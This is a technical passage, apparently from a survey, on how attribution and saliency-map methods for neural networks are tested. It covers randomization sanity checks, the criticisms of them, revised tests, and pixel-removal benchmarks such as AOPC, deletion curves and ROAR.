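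For a given image, the shares at one layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies the matrices of successive layers together. Suppose every layer has two units. The left unit passes 0.8 of its relevance to the left unit below and 0.2 to the right one, and the right unit passes on 0.3 and 0.7. The matrix is

| | From the left unit | From the right unit |
|---|---|---|
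| To the left unit | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| To the right unit | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the left output unit stands for "cat" and the right one for "dog", the maps after several layers are:

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.5625, 0.4375) |
| 8 | (0.602, 0.398) | (0.598, 0.402) |

The maps highlight different pixels after one layer but are almost identical after eight. Each extra layer replaces the two maps with weighted averages of them, which lie between the old maps, and both maps approach (0.6, 0.4).

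Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. As the number of non-negative matrices grows, their product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one column. The signal from the layers above can then change only the scale, or occasionally the sign, of the pattern that comes out. Rescaling the map for display hides any change of scale. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

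The speed of convergence matters because a real network has a limited number of layers. In a simulation with random positive matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became identical, to within the computer's precision, after seven multiplications. Convergence is slower in real convolutional layers because each filter covers only a small area, so relevance spreads sideways gradually. The upper layers can therefore still change which region of the map is bright, but not the details inside it. Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 with a mixed version of LRP that keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers but uses the positive rule in the convolutional ones. Randomizing the weights changed the brightness of different areas but left the fine structure in place.

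One study measured convergence by starting the backward pass from two unrelated random signals and comparing the directions of the results at lower layers, with a score of 1 meaning the same direction. It used 200 images and three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Almost all the methods with altered backward rules scored at least 0.99. For one photograph, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly the same. Replacing the correct class with a random one left the maps of the converging methods almost unchanged, with a structural similarity (SSIM) close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

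Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the fault because the standard image collections mostly show one object per picture, so there is rarely a second object that the map should distinguish from the first. They also acknowledge that the fault may not matter much for some tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features may be enough to make the prediction and no competing evidence is present.

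The z⁺ rule can also be described as a random walk, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extends this description to other backward rules. The walk starts at the output for a class and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each unit with a probability equal to its share. The map records where the walks end. After enough steps, the end point depends very little on the starting point. The paper compares the full paths in trained and randomized networks and finds that they can differ clearly even where the maps look alike. So the upper weights affect the calculation, but much of their effect is lost before it reaches the pixels.

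### Methods that keep negative numbers

The plain gradient also comes from a product of matrices, but those matrices contain negative numbers. For example, the matrix with columns (0, 1) and (-1, 0) rotates any signal by 90 degrees. Signals that start at right angles stay at right angles no matter how many times the matrix is applied, so maps for two classes never merge.

Negative numbers make it possible to avoid convergence but do not guarantee that a method will. One common version of LRP multiplies the positive shares by 2 and subtracts the negative shares, and Sixt and colleagues found that it still converged. With factors of 5 for the positive shares and 4 for the negative shares, it converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier.

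Gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM avoid this problem because they all use the true gradient. ε-LRP also avoids it, since it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP are unaffected because they don't use a backward pass.

DeepLIFT alters the backward pass but still preserves information from the upper layers. The version that Sixt and colleagues tested keeps separate totals for positive and negative contributions, but a negative weight moves a contribution from one total to the other. When they blocked this exchange, so that each total had its own chain of matrices, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. This is good evidence that DeepLIFT preserves the information because it mixes the signs.

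The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation. Which numbers this method removes depends on the backward signal itself, so its backward pass isn't a product of fixed matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both groups of methods. It shows that each method removes terms that point away from the layer's activations, which brings the backward signal closer to their direction. Each aligned layer then helps align the one below, until the map resembles the image. Randomizing the upper weights does not interrupt this process.

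The argument requires only that the weights favour no direction, so they need not follow a bell curve. The researchers tested this by giving VGG-16 different kinds of random weights. Maps made with weights spread evenly around a ring matched the image about as well as those made with bell-curve weights. Maps made with weights spread evenly between -1 and 1, which favour some directions, matched it less well. The match was also weaker in the trained VGG-16, whose filters are more alike and vary more in size. The theory therefore describes random networks better than the trained ones that people want to explain.

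Zheng and colleagues also deleted most of the upper weights instead of randomizing them. In the fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input units. The maps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues count this as evidence against the rank-one explanation, which implies that changes to the upper layers should not matter. But the explanation implies this only if convergence is complete, and Sixt and colleagues expect it to be incomplete in convolutional layers. The experiment does show that a method can fail the usual randomization test and still respond to other changes in the same weights.

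A map may also stay partly the same for a legitimate reason. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* points out that if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper weights can make the lake affect the output. Even a perfectly faithful map would then leave the lake blank before and after randomization.

### Why edges appear in a network with one filter

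Like guided backpropagation, the plain gradient can produce maps that look like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results.

Each pixel feeds into nine units, each through a different one of the filter's nine weights. The gradient at the pixel is the sum of the weights that connect it to active units. The pixel's brightness does not appear in this sum. Because each of the nine units is either active or inactive, the gradient can take at most 2⁹ = 512 values, and two pixels with the same local pattern of active units have the same gradient.

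A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose each unit adds 2 times the pixel on its left, 1 times its own pixel and -1 times the pixel on its right. The row goes from dark (1) to bright (5) and continues unchanged beyond both ends:

| Pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's total before the ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 | -2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unit active? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
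| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The gradient is 2 throughout both the dark and the bright area and changes only near the boundary, where one unit is off, so the map would show a flat background with a visible edge. Another random filter would give different values, but they would often change in the same place, which is why the outline can remain after the weights are randomized. If all the filter's weights were positive, however, every unit would be active and the map would be flat.

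This is compatible with the finding of Nie and colleagues that the gradient of a random network is noise, because the two networks differ in the last step. Theirs multiplies each filter's output at each position by a separate random weight, which scrambles the flat areas, whereas this one adds the outputs up. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to networks with many convolutional layers.

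### Multiplying by the input

For methods that multiply by the pixel values, a linear model is enough to show how the outline gets into the map. If f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w whatever the image is, and so is SmoothGrad, because averaging w over noisy copies gives w. With random weights, both maps are pure noise. Integrated gradients gives

(x - baseline) × w

With random weights and a black baseline, this is a noisy version of the image.

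The paper by Adebayo and colleagues has w/2 instead of w in this formula because of an extra α inside the integral, although the general definition elsewhere in the paper is correct. The factor should be w because completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output, and halved scores would add up to only half of it. The error halves every score, so it does not affect the argument about how the maps look.

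A small example shows how far this can raise the measured similarity of unrelated maps. Multiplying an image of 100 pixels, 80 black (0) and 20 white (1), by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps. If the maps use absolute values, the 80 black pixels tie for last place in both with a score of zero, and the white pixels fill the top 20 places in random order. The rank correlation between the maps is then about 0.98. If the maps keep the signs, about half the white pixels rank below the black ones, but which ones do is random and independent in each map, so the correlation averages zero.

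The effect is weaker in photographs, which have fewer black pixels. If the gradients are random and about equally large everywhere, a pixel's typical absolute score is proportional to its value, so a bird that is brighter than its background will stand out even in the map of a completely random network. With integrated gradients and a grey baseline, the pixels furthest from grey would stand out, whether light or dark.

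## Objections to the randomization tests, and revised tests

As the example with 80 black pixels shows, maps from a trained and a randomized network can look similar because of how a tester compares them. Sundararajan and Taly made this objection in 2018, in reply to the workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. Later critics objected to the choice of pictures, the similarity measures and the order in which testers randomize the layers. Most of them accept that a map should depend on the model it explains, but disagree about what a high or low similarity score proves.

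### Dropped signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly, who helped design integrated gradients, defended only that method, using only handwritten digits. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues had reported rank correlations close to 1 between integrated gradients maps before and after randomization. Sundararajan and Taly argued that the correlations were this high because Adebayo and colleagues had dropped the signs of the scores and included the black pixels, which score zero in every network and make up nearly 80% of a typical digit.

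The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. If a share p of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is about

3p / (3p + (1 - p)²)

This gives 0.98, as in the earlier example, when 80% of the pixels are black, and still gives 0.86 when half are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern in a simulation with random lists of 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a digit image.

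They then repeated the cascading randomization on 50 digits and measured the rank correlation in three ways:

| Scores compared | Correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Without signs, all pixels | close to 1 |
| Without signs, only pixels that are not black | about 0.4 |
| With signs, all pixels | 0.0 |

A correlation of 0.4 comes from multiplying the gradients in both maps by the same pixel values, not from agreement between the gradients. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424. A tester who takes absolute values should therefore compare the result with this baseline instead of with zero.

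In maps that showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 also switched sign as the randomization proceeded. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the scores fell towards zero along with the logit, as completeness requires, but rescaling each map for display hides this drop.

The signed correlations in the full paper by Adebayo and colleagues fell in the same way, which largely settles the dispute about the numbers. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that a careless picture can lose important information. They also say they have not shown integrated gradients to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown them to be untrustworthy.

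*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of multiplying by the input. It compared integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor xᵢ - x′ᵢ. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original map was about half what it was with the factor.

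They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The maps changed immediately, with or without the factor, and the typical cosine similarity (a measure of whether two lists of scores point in the same direction) was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible outline as a picture of a bird does. The researchers added up the scores for each word's list to get one score per word, so positive and negative scores cancelled.

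Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that results for images do not carry over directly to text. However, they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. The rank correlation for the image maps also fell to about zero after the first step, with or without the factor, so part of the difference between images and text probably comes from using different measures.

They recommend that users compare maps made with and without the factor. This is a useful check, but a map made without the factor is an average gradient. It measures sensitivity, and its scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

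### Pictures with only one object

An MNIST picture contains only a digit, and most ImageNet photographs have one main object near the centre. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a random network may respond to that object, as a trained network does, because there is little else to respond to. Faithful maps for the two networks could then look alike.

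They express this as a causal graph with four parts: the task T, the picture X, the model M (trained or random) and the map S. The picture and the model both affect the map. The task affects the model, which learned it, and also the kind of picture that the tester uses. This creates a second route between model and map, M ← T → X → S, and the usual remedy in causal inference is to compare the models within each task and then average over tasks:

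effect for picture x = sum over tasks t of [S(x; Mₜ) - S(x; M′)] × P(t given x)

Here Mₜ is the model trained on task t, M′ is the random model, and P(t given x) is the probability of the task given the picture. The test of Adebayo and colleagues corresponds to including only natural tasks, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason for this restriction and designed tasks for which a trained network should respond to different parts of the picture than a random one.

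For one task, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones, which it did perfectly. On whole digits, the trained network's guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network, although the method had seemed insensitive when the task was to name the digit.

They also added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

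The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. Each pair had one picture from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and one from another five that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld adapted a trained ResNet18 to this task until it reached about 77% accuracy. For a pair with an espresso, both methods' maps for the adapted network highlighted only the espresso. Their maps for a random network and for the ResNet18 before it learned the task covered both pictures.

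These are example images for two methods, without similarity scores. The images do show that guided backpropagation is not the same as an edge detector, which would have drawn both photographs in every case. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both methods pass the revised test, so the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient. They think this may mean the test is too weak to distinguish between methods.

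Their formula shows whether a method ever responds to the model, but a user needs to know whether it does so for a particular task. If the maps stay the same for naming digits but change for detecting halved digits, the average effect is not zero. The maps still don't help explain how a network names digits.

The results are also compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation maps depend little on the upper layers, because Yona and Greenfeld replaced whole networks. Learning to ignore the baboon probably changes a network's lower layers too. The maps might therefore show which object a network responds to without explaining why it chose one class over another.

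Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that a failed test is evidence about a particular combination of method, network and task, and does not prove that the method ignores the weights everywhere.

### A clash with occlusion tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the model randomization test with a test that covers parts of the image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three trained classifiers. In each photograph, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches one by one with blurred versions and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. A larger fall suggests that the map gave high scores to patches that mattered to the classifier.

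The two tests ranked the methods in roughly opposite orders. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the occlusion test, but worse in the randomization test.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion tests also have weaknesses, so the disagreement between the tests doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. Several of these researchers had also helped invent LRP, which had done poorly on the randomization test. But their explanation of the disagreement is mathematical, and others can check it independently.

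Both results could be right for guided backpropagation. Its maps leave out much of the background. In a photograph of a single object, what remains probably includes much of the evidence for the class, so blurring it lowers the probability of that class. A map can therefore do well on the blurring test without distinguishing the class from other classes. Randomizing the upper layers can show whether the map makes that distinction.

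### Why noise does well

Sundararajan and Taly had shown that a high similarity score may be misleading. Binder and colleagues showed that a low one may be too. For each patch, SSIM multiplies a factor for the average scores by this one:

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance in map A + variance in map B + C)

C is a small constant. Suppose C is 0.01 and both variances are 1. If the covariance between the patches is 0.5, the factor is 1.01/2.01, or about 0.5. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the covariance is not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest only when the covariance is zero, a condition that random noise meets.

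A noisy method therefore has an advantage in this test even if its maps contain no information about the model. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which may be one reason gradient methods did well. The score cannot separate the effect of the random weights from noise already in the maps.

Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. For suitably scaled maps that average about zero, unrelated noise gives a mean squared difference of about 2. Binder and colleagues found values close to 2 for the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

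They also criticize the usual way of scaling the maps, which divides each one by its largest absolute score, because one extreme pixel can change the scale of the whole map. They divide by the root mean square of all the scores instead, which is more stable but less suited to displaying the maps as images.

### What remains after randomizing the upper layers

Even a map with no noise may stay partly the same after randomization for good reasons. One reason is that the upper layers cannot restore information that the lower layers have discarded, as in the example of the lake. Binder and colleagues illustrated this by keeping VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomizing everything above it, with five different sets of random weights. The LRP maps still marked the outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick, and grass and skin stayed mostly blank.

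Another reason applies to networks such as ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input. Randomizing the block leaves that copy intact. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer and found that the logits for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their original values. The LRP map barely changed, which was appropriate because the network had not changed much either. This is mainly a problem for tests that randomize a single layer.

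The third reason is that large activations tend to remain influential under random weights. Consider a unit in a newly randomized layer that receives two equally large sets of activations. Every activation in the strong set is at least ten times as large as any in the weak set. If the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, the contribution of each set is a random number centred on zero, and the typical size for the weak set is at most a tenth of that for the strong set. The ratio of two such numbers follows a known distribution, the Cauchy distribution. If the strong set's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak set's contribution is at least as large is no more than

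1/2 - arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.032

or about 3%. The limit depends on the sizes of the sets. It rises to about 6% if the weak set has four times as many activations, and to 25% if it has a hundred times as many. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found that they were small in practice.

The parts of a photograph that activate the lower layers most strongly will probably still stand out after randomization. But the theorem applies to one unit at a time, and a large activation is as likely to get a negative random weight as a positive one. The signs of the scores should therefore still change, and Binder and colleagues say the problem is worst when a tester compares absolute scores.

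They still agree with Adebayo and colleagues that changing a model's weights should change its maps. They conclude that testers should use the similarity score only as a pass-or-fail test of whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. A method whose maps change more than another's is not necessarily more faithful.

### Two revised tests

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) proposed two revised tests, called Smooth and Efficient. They describe their experiments in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

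Like SmoothGrad, the Smooth version averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, but it can do this for any attribution method. It then compares the average map for the original network with the average map for the randomized one. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 copies.

With ImageNet photographs, removing noise before the test clearly raised the SSIM scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, so they did worse. The scores of guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule hardly changed. This supports the claim that noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap between any two methods narrowed only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise of this kind seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Hedström and colleagues also note that noise is arguably a property of a method, and that removing it before the test may misrepresent how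 the method performs in use.

The Efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and calculates the relative increase after all the weights have become random:

result = (complexity after - complexity before) / complexity before

To measure complexity, the tester sorts a map's scores into 100 bins by size and calculates the entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. With only four bins, for example, a map with 70% of its scores in one bin and 10% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.94. If the randomized network's map has evenly spread scores, its entropy is 1.39, and the test result is a 47% increase. The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map for it should be less orderly.

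Hedström and colleagues tried this on ten methods with four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. They also included maps of random numbers, which should rank last. These ranked lower than in the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below them.

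The Efficient version is seriously limited because entropy ignores where the scores are. If randomization moved all the highlights from a dog to the grass behind it, the same scores would fall into the same bins and the result would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map. A map's entropy can also rise while it highlights much the same places. The test may be useful alongside a direct comparison of maps, but it is a poor replacement for one.

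Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of each version, using a procedure from their earlier work. A reliable test should give stable results after small changes to the images or weights, and different results after severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of the two new versions scored highest in all 16 settings, but most of the gains were modest. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and no version scored above 0.74.

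The order of randomization also matters. Binder and colleagues suggested starting at the lowest layer and working up. When this was tested, the networks' accuracy fell to chance after the first step in either order, but the maps changed faster when the lowest layers were randomized first. Maps from guided backpropagation and from LRP with the z⁺ rule, which had barely changed when randomization started at the top, now changed more.

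Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested passes a pass-or-fail test, since all the maps changed to some degree, but a test that counts any change as a pass is too lenient to reject any of them. Randomizing from the bottom layer up also immediately replaces the filters that guided backpropagation depends on, so a tester who wants to know whether a map responds to the upper layers should still randomize those first.

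### Making the classes compete for pixels

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) changed the maps instead of the test. They noticed that gradient times input often gives the same pixel a positive score for several classes. Their method calculates each pixel's score for every class. It keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if it is the pixel's highest score across all classes, and a negative score only if it is the lowest. It sets all other pixels to zero.

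With three classes, the map for "husky" might look like this:

| Pixel on | "Husky" | "Wolf" | "Cat" | Competitive map for "husky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Snow | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ear | -1 | -2 | 1 | 0 |
| Collar | -3 | -1 | 2 | -3 |

In a randomized network, each of k classes is equally likely to have the highest score for a pixel. Gupta and Arora therefore expect each pixel to be removed from the chosen class's map with probability 1 - 1/k, which leaves the map almost blank. Their rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so the share of pixels that remain should be closer to 2/k, but that is still only 0.2% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In a trained network, the chosen class has a much higher logit than most of the others, so by completeness its scores have a higher sum, and more pixels should remain in its map.

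The results match this prediction. On VGG-19, the competitive map of a bird went almost blank as soon as Gupta and Arora randomized any layer, while the bird stayed visible in the ordinary gradient times input map. Competition also removed much of the bird's outline from LRP maps on VGG-16. In a label randomization test with handwritten digits, it removed the outline of a 3 that was still visible in the gradient times input map. Gupta and Arora show these results as example images and give no similarity scores.

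Passing the test in this way is weak evidence that the maps are better, because the rule would blank out most pixels in any random network. The rule also discards real contributions. In the table, the snow adds 2 to the logit for "husky", but the map shows zero for the snow because it adds more to "wolf". Leaving out the snow may be reasonable when explaining why the network preferred "husky" to "wolf", but it is an error when explaining what produced the "husky" score.

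### How recent papers use the test

Papers from 2026 still use the model randomization test, and some take the objections into account. *Playing the Network Backward*, for example, leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and instead reports two other measures, the rank correlation of absolute scores and the histogram-of-gradients measure. This only partly answers the criticism, because Binder and colleagues found that noise also does well by rank correlation, and that dropping the signs of the scores makes the mismatch worse.

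*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result of a randomization test can depend on the measure of similarity. The paper introduces a vision transformer that produces its own map, and tests it by randomizing all the weights. The maps before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure, but their rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, hardly more than the 0.10 expected by chance.

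Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and of similar size. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3) and (1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0) rank four patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. The paper concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps of this kind.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a looser version of the test. It randomizes ten layers chosen at random and scores each method as one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the maps before and after randomization. Taking the absolute value creates a new problem, because a map that reverses completely, with a correlation of -1, gets the same score as one that doesn't change. The paper also shuffles the pixels of the image and checks that the maps change. Passing this check is little evidence that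 a map depends on the model, because an edge detector would pass it easily.

Researchers now also use random baselines to test sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large collection. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with learned weights and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automatic ratings of how well a short description fits a feature were similar for both, although the gap was wider for small models. The features differed, however, with those from random models more often responding to just one or a few words. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and held parts of the autoencoder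 at or near random values. Their best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained and untrained autoencoders on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Some measures clearly separated the two, but one gave the untrained autoencoder the higher score.

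## Experiments that remove the highlighted pixels

In a removal test, the tester deletes or replaces pixels in order of their scores and records how the classifier's output changes. This is a more direct check of whether the highlighted pixels matter to the classifier, which randomization tests can't show because they compare maps with each other. If the map is faithful, removing its top-scored pixels should change the output more than removing others. Nobody has to decide in advance what the map should highlight, so a map can score well for highlighting the road beneath a car if the classifier recognizes cars partly by the road.

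### Pixel flipping

In a black-and-white picture of a digit, a tester can remove a pixel by flipping it from black to white or the reverse. Bach and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in this way when they proposed it in 2015, and *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) calls the procedure pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs:

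1. Divide the photograph into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the top-ranked patch with random colours and record the class's score.
3. Continue down the ranking until 100 patches, or 15.7% of the photograph, are gone.

The result is the average fall in the class's score, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If S₀ is the score for the intact photograph and Sₖ the score after k of L patches are gone,

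AOPC = [(S₀ - S₀) + (S₀ - S₁) + ... + (S₀ - S_L)] / (L + 1)

averaged over all photographs. A higher AOPC is better.

On 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, LRP had the highest AOPC and DeconvNet came second. The plain gradient did worst, and on one collection of scenes it did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues point out that the gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, while the test replaces whole patches. A low AOPC is therefore not evidence that the gradient measures sensitivity incorrectly.

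### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two scores that cover the whole image. For the deletion score, the tester sets pixels to zero from the highest-scored to the lowest, plots the class's probability against the share of pixels removed, and measures the area under the curve. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a lower area is better. Suppose two maps of the same photograph give these probabilities:

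| Share removed | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The area under the curve is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For map A, the area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.2. For map B, it is 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.4. Map A does better on this test because its area is smaller.

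To compute the insertion score, the tester instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-scored pixels first. If the map is good, the probability rises early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements in the two tests for practical reasons. If the tester restores an oval region on a plain background, the classifier may mistake it for a balloon. A blurred background makes such errors less likely. Blurring doesn't work well for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

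They used the scores to evaluate their own method, RISE, which covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the class's probability high. With the classifier ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. This advantage is partly to be expected, since the deletion test darkens parts of the image, as RISE does to build its maps.

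*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It prefers deletion because the first altered images are still close to the original, while insertion starts from an image very unlike the original.

### Damaged images, and the reply of retraining

The main objection to all these tests is missingness bias, which means that the output may fall because the damaged image looks strange, regardless of which pixels are gone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there and the original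 network couldn't use it.

Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Make a map for every training and test image, using the original network.
2. Replace the top-scored 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

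If the map found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), and trained five networks for each setting. They included a random ranking and an edge detector for comparison. With 90% of the pixels gone, the new networks had these accuracies:

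| Pixels ranked by | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing removed) | 76.68% | 66.65% |
| Random order | 63.53% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% |

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap, where removing 90% of the pixels left accuracy at 65.02%. The last two rows are variants of SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. Both tended to remove whole objects, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these variants did so much better.

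The first three methods did poorly partly because their scores kept their signs. A signed ranking puts the strongest evidence against a class last, so the tester removes it last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which ranks pixels only by the size of their scores, all three methods did slightly better than random, so the verdict "no better than random" applies only to signed maps.

Integrated gradients also did poorly on this test in later experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, whether integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked them. Grad-CAM did well in that paper and in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which concludes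 that satisfying axioms such as completeness doesn't ensure a good result.

### Whether a retrained network is the right judge

A new network may rely on different pixels from the network the map explains. For example, a faithful map of the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them would highlight the snow. If a tester removes the snow from every photograph and trains a new network, that network can learn to recognize the animal's face instead and may be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to a correct map. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR results are more informative about how well a method finds the key features of a dataset than about a particular model.

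Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may stay high when the remaining pixels contain the same information. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a map, and that testing several levels of removal should reveal a sharp drop once all the redundant pixels are gone. In the wolf example, however, accuracy would drop sharply only after the tester also removed the face, which the original classifier never used.

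Their own demonstration has a related problem. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy soon fell, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone. They concluded that retraining had correctly shown that the ranking was bad.

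But the original model probably did use the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features contained the same random noise, and a model can subtract noise that it can measure. For example, if one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, the first minus the second gives the signal. The second feature contains no information about the signal by itself, yet removing it changes the output. So the fall in accuracy without retraining at least partly reflected the original model's use of these features. A retrained model could cancel the noise using only the four informative features.

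### Information in the shape of the gap

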